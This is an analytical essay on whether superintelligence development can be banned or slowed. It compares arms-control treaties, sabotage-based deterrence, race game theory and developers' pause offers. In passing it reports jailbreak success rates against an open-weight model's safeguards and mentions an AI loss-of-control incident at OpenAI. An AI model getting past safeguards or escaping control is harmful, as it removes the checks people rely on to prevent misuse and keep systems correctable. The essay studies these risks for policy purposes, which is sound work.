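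| Chemical weapons (1993) | Partly; stockpiles and factories are large | Mostly against people without protection | A dedicated inspectorate | Syrian attacks after Syria joined in 2013; nerve-agent poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia |
| Spread of nuclear weapons (1968) | Quite, because of fuel plants and test explosions | Very, as a deterrent | UN inspectors, backed by sanctions and occasionally force | Iraq's secret programme, found in 1991; North Korea's bomb |
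| Ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | Very; scientists can measure them in the air | Very, but substitutes existed | National governments, with limits on trade with outsiders | Smuggling in the 1990s; illegal production in eastern China in the 2010s |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing (no binding worldwide treaty) | Barely, until a child is born | Little so far | National laws, funders and other scientists | Gene-edited babies in China, announced in 2018 |

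The biological weapons treaty is the strongest warning that a state may sign a ban and then break it. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but within about two years of signing it had set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Because the treaty had no inspections, countries that complied could not reassure those that suspected them of cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their sites in 1991.

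Research into better algorithms resembles this case, because it needs few visible materials and looks like legitimate work. Large training runs are much easier to spot, and in that respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons. Under the nuclear treaty, the bomb has spread much less than Kennedy feared, and only nine countries have it today.

The nuclear comparison also fails because a ban on superintelligence would mainly restrict the two countries closest to building it, which are also the two most able to refuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred its other members from acquiring them. A ban on superintelligence would be easier in one respect, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up.

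The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons is a useful model for the text of an AI ban. It forbids any toxic chemical intended for a weapon and also lists particular substances for inspectors to watch, so a new poison made for a weapon is illegal even before it is listed. The British bill likewise combines a broad definition with a list of precursors. But the treaty also lets members demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and in its first 25 years none of them did. If governments were too cautious to use the same right under an AI treaty, it would do little to deter a secret project.

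The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case. It has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and every country in the UN has joined. As in AI, a few companies dominated the industry. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as the draft AI treaty would cut off chip supplies to non-members, and richer countries paid poorer ones to comply. But a refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, whereas a government that wants military dominance may not accept narrow medical AI as a substitute for superintelligence.

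The illegal production in China also shows that a violation of that treaty could go unnoticed for years without doing much damage. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after a crackdown. The violation slowed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. If a secret AI project ran for five years before anyone noticed, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

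Cloning and gene editing are the closest precedents for the restraint Grace hopes for. She notes that countries with very different cultures have largely held back from human genetic modification without explicitly coordinating, although it might make them more competitive. Shared disapproval can restrain scientists who want respectable careers. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, Chinese colleagues condemned him and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

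It worked, though, on a technology that would be slow to bring benefits. A country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait about 20 years for the first adults, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Frontier developers also have billions of dollars, large staffs and political allies, which no cloning industry had. Grace's other examples include American regulators' ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. That ban is good evidence that governments will hold back valuable work out of caution. But most of her examples concern slowing a technology down, which is easier than making sure nobody ever completes it.

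Several of these agreements also followed a frightening event. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed the treaty 28 months later. The Hugging Face attack alarmed many leaders but did little economic damage. A worse incident might change Trump's mind, or convince each side that it needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

### A coalition against superintelligence projects

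Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban could work without every country's consent. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book, they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, just as North Korea's leader doesn't want to start a nuclear war. They say that people who imagine a country defecting are picturing a leader who expects a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, odds that Yudkowsky and Soares consider badly wrong.

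If a leader believed them anyway, a coalition could intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. A hostile government would probably back down. If it didn't, coalition members might have to use force, and they should say so clearly beforehand so that nobody miscalculates. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

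A coalition like this removes the need for about 190 signatures, but it still needs those of the United States and China, which are the hardest to get. Both would have to be members because they are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and nobody could safely use force against either. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the coalition would form once leaders understood the danger. That may be true, but their plan then depends on persuading heads of government that extinction is almost certain, when many safety researchers put the risk much lower. A leader who put it at 10% might still prefer running a careful domestic project to going to war.

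The Iranian precedent is also weaker than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing one site can also make the next one harder to detect, since the country may suspend cooperation with UN inspectors, as Iran did within weeks of the strike.

A coalition of smaller countries could use economic pressure instead. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and to halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement. The countries behind the September call would have some leverage if they acted together, since European customers are valuable to American developers and the Dutch government can stop ASML's exports. But the United States could retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding American components that ASML's machines need. A company that believed it was about to build superintelligence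 might also accept losing its European sales for a few years, so economic pressure is more likely to secure better testing than a halt to the most dangerous work.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might also restrain one another without forming a coalition or trusting each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

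Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they might be at that state's mercy if it succeeded and might die if it went out of control. They could start by spying and then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. They want governments to keep it stable by making clear which actions each side would respond to, and how, by building data centres away from cities, and by letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance.

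Some simple arithmetic shows how good the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a project costs C, superintelligence would be worth V to the government that built it, and rivals have a probability q of wrecking the project. The government's expected gain is

(1 − q)V − C

which is negative only if q is greater than 1 − C/V. If superintelligence is worth five times what the project costs, rivals need more than an 80% chance of success. If it is worth 20 times the cost, they need more than 95%. The fear of retaliation lowers the bar, and so does any doubt about whether the government could control what it built. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent military supremacy would put V very high, and such a government is exactly the one that rivals would most need to deter.

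Sabotage has had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a delay is still valuable, and that a state can repeat the attack whenever its rival gets close. AI companies also have thousands of staff and complicated software, which gives saboteurs many possible targets.

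The theory is vaguest about what should provoke an attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which everyone can recognise, a bid for AI dominance might look like a company training its next commercial model. If states wait for clear evidence, recursive self-improvement may take a project past the danger point before they act, but if they act early, they may attack harmless projects and start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce this problem with transparency, but MAIM would then need some of the inspections and agreed thresholds it was meant to avoid.

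Fear of sabotage would also encourage governments to bury data centres, scatter training among many sites and move the work into secret military programmes. These measures would make a later treaty harder to verify, but they also take time and money, so they might slow a project down.

Unlike a ban, MAIM would let a state keep improving its AI as long as its rivals did not feel threatened enough to attack, even if the models were becoming harder to control. Two countries advancing at the same speed might never provoke each other, and could reach superintelligence together. To prevent that, they would have to tell each other in advance that they would treat any superintelligence project, even a cautious one run by an ally, as a reason for sabotage.

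## What happens if only some developers stop?

The managers of a frontier developer could halt training tomorrow without waiting for a treaty, and a single government could order every company on its territory to do the same. Many people at these companies fear where the race is heading, but few want their own employer to drop out first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

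A company can believe superintelligence is dangerous and keep developing it without being hypocritical. Suppose its managers think superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if their rivals build it without them, but only a 15% chance if they stay in the race, because they would be more careful. They would rather nobody built it, but they can't bring that about alone. By their own estimates, they should keep going. Their investors also want them to keep going, so outsiders have reason to be wary of those estimates.

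### Two versions of the race

Axios calls the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does. The two numbers in each cell of the table below show how good the result is for company A and then for company B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B stops, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

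Inspections alone don't solve this problem, because A still does best by racing when it is certain that B has stopped. They help only if cheating has consequences. A penalty worth more than one point would make stopping the better choice in every case. B could also punish A by racing again. Suppose the companies receive these payoffs every month for a year, and B resumes as soon as inspectors catch A. A gains a point for each month it cheats unnoticed and loses a point for each month afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if it hides its cheating for more than six months. This threat won't deter A if it can build superintelligence before anyone notices.

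The game changes if each company would rather stop together than win alone, for instance because its managers think the winner might lose control of what it builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

| Assurance game | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B, so once both have stopped or both are racing, neither has a reason to switch alone. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stop too. If the payoff for being left behind were −5 instead of 1, A would need to be about 88% sure. Verification can solve this game without any penalty, because A only needs proof that B has stopped.

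Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how dangerous they think it is to win. Suppose managers value a safe victory at 100, a joint stop at 80 and a catastrophe at zero. They prefer to win alone if they put the risk of catastrophe below 20%, and to stop together if they put it higher. Frightening evidence such as the Hugging Face attack can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any new law. But managers of different companies disagree about the risk, and one developer that thinks it is low can keep several others racing even if they would prefer a joint stop. If A has the preferences in the second table and B has those in the first, B will race, and A will race because it expects B to.

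### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic has publicly claimed to have the preferences of a player in an assurance game. Its *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and warned that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so.

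A coordinated pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with each able to check the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that Anthropic thinks the world needs.

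In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic's warning was "a genuine call to slow down". He also said a slowdown was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI a few months later. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work.

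The timing added to the suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). On 9 June it released two more advanced models. The industry analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it of seeking government intervention to protect its position. The AI researcher Gary Marcus criticized the evidence, which he thought showed faster programming under human supervision rather than AI that improves itself.

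Releasing new models doesn't contradict the offer, because Anthropic never promised to stop alone. Mueller's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because a freeze does favour whoever is in front, which gives followers a reason to refuse even if the leader is sincere. The larger weakness is that the offer requires no sacrifice from Anthropic for now. "We expect" is not a commitment, and nobody can yet call on the company to honour it because the verification system doesn't exist. Anthropic could make the offer more believable by letting inspectors into its own data centres before its rivals do, which would be a sacrifice whatever the rivals did next.

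### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Companies that stay in the race also decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

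A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values winning over losing at s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

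s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if that expression is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. It ends up at

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, and at complete safety if its lead is larger than e. In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when μ is 2, which means that luck and skill can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

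| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column at both levels of enmity. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

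A team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to cut corners, so openness between developers raises the risk when it reveals how good their models are. But an inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped training without revealing its capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race gives no reason to avoid that kind of openness. They suggest escaping the race by building trust, merging projects and making agreements.

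The effect of a partial ban depends on which team stops. Take three teams with publicly known capabilities of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.1, and an enmity of 1. The leader is ahead by 0.6, so it runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the runner-up stops, the lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. If the leader stops, the remaining two teams are only 0.1 apart and the risk rises to 90%. This happens even though all three teams are equally conscientious, meaning they want the same things and differ only in skill.

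These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that complete safety is possible and that teams know how to achieve it, which many safety researchers would deny. It also leaves out the possibility that everyone stops. But it explains well why removing the front-runner can be worse than removing nobody.

### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Opponents of a partial ban usually add that the followers are less careful than the leaders. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) expected a pause in Western countries to push work into illegal laboratories that would rent computers abroad. The least safety-minded researchers would move to companies in countries that hadn't paused, and governments there would invest more to seize the lead. Loopholes in the definition of a frontier model would also let some projects continue in the West.

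There is evidence that some followers take fewer precautions against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Five months earlier, Anthropic had let only trusted defenders use its own first model with this ability. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have found much the same. An earlier Zhipu model refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

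A developer whose models refuse to help criminals can still lose control of them. The worst known loss of control, the attack on Hugging Face, happened at OpenAI, one of the companies that a Western ban would stop. A follower with weak safeguards makes misuse more likely as soon as it releases a model, but it is no more likely than a leader to lose control of a superintelligence until it is close to building one.

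It would also have trouble getting there. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Researchers who moved to such a company would have far fewer chips to work with, at least while export controls held. The displacement argument is strongest against a voluntary stop by one American company, whose staff and customers could move to another with just as many chips, and weaker against a law that binds all American companies.

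### How much time would it gain?

If the followers don't depend on the leaders, they will reach a dangerous capability at the same time whether or not the leaders stop. A unilateral stop therefore delays the capability by at most the length of the leaders' lead. A pause shorter than the lead delays it only by the length of the pause. For example, if the leaders are three months ahead and pause for two, they still get there first, two months later than they would have.

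L may be close to zero for a single company. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) described the three leading American companies taking turns in first place in September and October 2026. If one of them stopped, another would probably reach the same capability within weeks.

If every American developer stopped, the most advanced models still being developed would be Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking each open-weight model's score on a set of benchmarks and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both leading and trailing developers may have better models that they haven't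 released, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

The gap looks larger in some fields. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months on slightly older models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the private ones are probably the better guide. If followers were independent, a stop by all the American developers would therefore gain between three and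 ten months.

### Followers who learn from leaders

But followers do depend on leaders, and Epoch AI describes several ways this saves them effort. Researchers change employers and talk to each other. A breakthrough at one company also shows the others that something is possible, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with much less compute.

Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that this might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to transfer the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a much smaller model can't absorb everything, and a follower still has to let its models learn by trial and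 error.

If the leaders stopped, followers could still copy everything up to that point, but they would then have to find their own way. Suppose they take L months to catch up with where the leaders stopped, and afterwards advance at a fraction f of the speed the leaders would have kept up. The delay becomes

L + T × (1/f − 1)

With a gap of three months and a capability that the leaders would have reached in a year, this gives:

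| Followers' speed after catching up | Delay |
|---|---|
| A third faster than the leaders | None |
| The same | 3 months |
| Three-quarters as fast | 7 months |
| Half as fast | 15 months |

So L is a maximum only if followers can keep up the leaders' pace on their own. The top row shows the scenario Belrose fears, in which talent and government money pour into the countries that continue development.

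The other rows seem more likely while chips are scarce. Many of the most important ideas, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, and experiments to find the next ones need a lot of compute. Epoch AI also expects leaders to gain more from using their own best models for research, an advantage that followers wouldn't have. However, 佘 points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation, and that the company credits its previous model's success to original designs. This is some evidence of independence, but Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers before then, and a few months is a short time to judge by.

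Whether the extra time is worth having depends on who uses it. Suppose, as in one of Bostrom's examples, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that the leaders would have run a 10% risk. A three-month delay is then worthwhile only if the risk from the followers' project would have been no more than 10.3% at the start of the delay. With a 15-month delay, the limit rises to about 11.4%. A stop that passes the lead to a developer even slightly less careful could therefore easily do more harm than good, unless safety research is much more productive than in Bostrom's example or governments use the delay to stop the followers too.

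Some of Belrose's critics saw a pause in a few countries as a stopgap while governments negotiated stronger international rules. "What if it doesn't?" Belrose replied, meaning that a partial pause might never lead to a global one and would then have to be justified on its own merits. That demand is fair, because a country that halts its own developers shows that it is serious but can no longer offer to halt them in exchange for a rival doing the same.

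### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Even a pause that everyone obeyed might cause problems later. Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped large training runs while chips kept improving. When the pause ended, developers could use all the improvements at once. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Belrose calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year pause. AI would then improve suddenly, and researchers would have little time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrived.

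At that rate, a short pause would create very little overhang from chips, which would be about 15% better after six months and 32% better after a year. Better algorithms could add much more. If researchers kept improving them at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, two years of progress in chips and algorithms would together produce a sixteenfold gain, as much as ten years of progress in chips alone. Researchers probably couldn't sustain that rate without large training runs to test their ideas, but a pause that didn't restrict algorithm research would still create a sizeable overhang.

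Supporters of a pause answer that a good one would cover chips and research too, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, although they would still need many to run existing models. Governments could then lift the limits gradually. If they let developers double the effective size of their training runs every six months, a sixteenfold gain would take two years. Belrose accepts that this would help but doubts that politicians would manage it, because ending the pause would become a partisan fight and pressure to lift it quickly would grow as other countries caught up. Governments might also delay ending the pause because they feared the jump that would follow, and the delay would make that jump larger.

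The overhang argument assumes that progress would be gradual without a pause. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, and Belrose gave evidence for it, but it is weaker now. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If AI systems start to design their successors, a sudden leap could come even without a pause, and an extra year to prepare might be worth having even if it made the leap somewhat larger.

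In a partial pause, mostly the developers who stopped would build up an overhang. Suppose the leaders are three months ahead, pause for nine and then resume. If the followers have kept up the old pace, the leaders restart six months behind, with better chips and a strong incentive to hurry. A two-month pause would leave them only one month ahead, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take fewer precautions when the lead is narrower. A company that pauses alone for two months therefore has to learn enough about safety in that time to make up for the closer race that follows.

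## Why try to influence the leading developers instead?

A company that stops alone may only lose its place to a rival. Many people who fear AI therefore want the leading developers to keep going, but more carefully. Their argument has five steps:

1. A ban on superintelligence works only if it binds everyone able to build one.
2. No law or treaty can bind some of them.
3. A few developers decide when the most dangerous systems first appear and how safe they are.
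4. Those developers respond to pressure from staff, customers, campaigners and governments.
5. People who want to reduce the danger should therefore try to influence these developers instead of seeking a ban.

Amodei's essay of November 2026, which calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", is the fullest recent statement of this view.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends mostly on what developers do, and he rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. A company is less likely to lose control of a model if it trains the model carefully, can see what is happening inside it and is willing to hold it back. Amodei believes such a company can also reduce the risk from everyone else's models.

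Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because they liked one of its responsible practices. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it.

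Some outside evidence supports the claim about recruits. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic benefited most as AI staff avoided companies they considered reckless. But Amodei doesn't count how many practices have spread this way, and he runs the company that benefits from this account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise its practices without caring much about them.

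Recruits also can't make every precaution profitable. A rival will copy a practice if the staff and customers it gains are worth more than the practice costs. Publishing test results is cheap, but slowing down is one of the most expensive precautions. Holding back a model for a year could cost billions of dollars, and it would drive away engineers who want to work on the most advanced systems. A race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible precautions much more easily than expensive ones.

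Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the company in front, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. This is not worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", as he thinks they are. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts in a footnote that this works to some extent, but in October he told the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that setting an example is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin had also criticised Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

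Suppose that safety researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in Bostrom's example, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings superintelligence forward by six months. The world would lose six months of safety work, which would have cut a 10% risk to about 9.5%. By this rough calculation, the example Anthropic sets would have to reduce the risk across the industry by about a twentieth just to offset the loss. That seems achievable if safety is mostly a matter of good engineering. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that it is, because otherwise even a company at "the top" would build something it couldn't control.

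### From "untenable" to pacing

In January 2026, Amodei was more pessimistic about slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he thought authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to convince them to stop unless an agreement could be meaningfully enforced.

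By September Amodei was calling on companies to slow down, because of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. Both make slowing down more necessary without making it easier, so if it was impossible in January, it would still have been impossible in September. He had therefore probably overstated the obstacles, and he may be overstating the obstacles to a ban now.

The January essay did leave room for what Amodei called "a slight moderation". Democracies would deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold them back for a few years, and then spend the lead on building AI more carefully. The size of the lead limits how much they can slow down. If the leaders would reach a dangerous capability in T months at full speed and the followers would arrive L months later, the leaders still arrive first as long as they work at more than

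T / (T + L)

of their full speed. With a year to go and a three-month lead, they can afford to slow down only to 80%. With a two-year lead, they could work at a third of full speed. The limit is looser if the followers depend on copying the leaders, because they would then slow down too.

This plan depends on control over the supply of chips, as a ban would. If export controls can keep authoritarian countries years behind, inspectors who track the same chips should be able to help enforce an agreement, at least for those years. Amodei's reasoning is therefore strong against a long halt by the democracies alone, but much weaker against a halt that China had also accepted.

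The first two steps of the argument are therefore weak. A ban doesn't have to bind everyone to be worth having, since even a few years' delay could save lives, and countries without many chips could join later. The most important builders that supposedly can't be bound are in the United States and China, whose governments could bind them but have chosen not to.

### How much do the leaders control?

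It is easier to defend the claim that a few developers decide how the most dangerous systems first appear. If a model escapes human control because it is more capable than any before it, one of the three leading American companies will probably have trained it. These companies have less control over misuse, because a criminal can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

The leaders also feel pressure to be less careful. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Investors add to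 the pressure. Anthropic went public in November, raising more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei agrees that commerce can drive a race to the bottom and claims only that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares this worry but questions whether companies should police themselves at all, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning.

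Holden Karnofsky makes a version of the argument that relies less on rivals caring about their reputations. He is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who owns a large stake in the company. He hopes that careful developers will come to outnumber careless ones and then restrain them. A careful company can earn money for safety research without releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already have. It can also develop precautions cheap enough that even a company that doubts the danger will adopt them.

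Karnofsky expects voluntary standards to help even if they are vague. Once several leading companies have signed up, the ones that refuse look odd and have more trouble hiring. Governments can later turn the standard into law, often by recruiting the people who wrote it. Something similar happened when campaigners persuaded one food company after another to treat farm animals better. He concedes that the plan fails if attacking with AI is much easier than defending with it, because a few dangerous systems could then overwhelm many safe ones.

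He also thinks that many AI developers don't believe in the danger and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. There is less reason to think so now than a year ago. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a warning about losing control of AI, and Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for pacing. Responding favourably is easy, but people who saw no danger would have little reason to do it.

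### If the builders are few enough to influence, are they few enough to ban?

Supporters of a ban can also cite the small number of leading developers. If campaigners can find and pressure three companies, a legislature could regulate those companies with a single law. Controlling them by law should even be easier than persuading them, since a government has inspectors and prosecutors that campaigners lack.

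Defenders of influence can reply that it helps even if only some companies respond. If two of three companies improve their security, the public is somewhat safer, whereas a ban that binds only two of three may just change which company wins the race. This is a good answer for most dangers, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a company that ignores all persuasion is as dangerous as one that escapes a ban.

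A better reply is that influence only has to reach the companies in front today, while a ban also has to stop everyone who could replace them while it lasts, including Chinese companies, secret state projects and eventually small teams with better algorithms. A ban lasting decades would have to stop many more developers than today's leaders, but one lasting a year or two would have to stop few others, because few could catch up in time. The objection is therefore a good argument for a short halt, which an American law could impose on all the American leaders at once, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

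Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei that one company stopping alone would be useless. If Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, they argue in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, its backers might well replace him, and if he succeeded, another company would build superintelligence anyway. Amodei concludes that careful people should be among the builders, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop all the builders together, and that a plan which fails if Altman refuses "is no plan at all". They want policymakers to consult experts on chips and data centres, and to give the heads of AI companies no say.

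A company shouldn't have a veto over rules meant to restrain it. But governments will still need information that only the companies have, such as how a model behaved in testing, and officials can demand it without letting the companies decide what follows. Some of the tools for influencing companies would help officials get this information. For example, an embedded evaluator who can confirm that a company is slowing AI development could also confirm that it has stopped.

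### Would better conduct protect the world only for months?

The leading developers are only a few months ahead. If the developers behind them will soon have the same capabilities and fewer scruples, careful leaders only delay the danger.

One answer is that the leaders could use those months for safety research, with their most advanced models doing much of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous blogger CA23 (2026) thinks this is what Anthropic really intends. CA23 expects Anthropic to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead to work on alignment, and then finish the race. It would then gamble on a decisive act to secure the world against other dangerous AI. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

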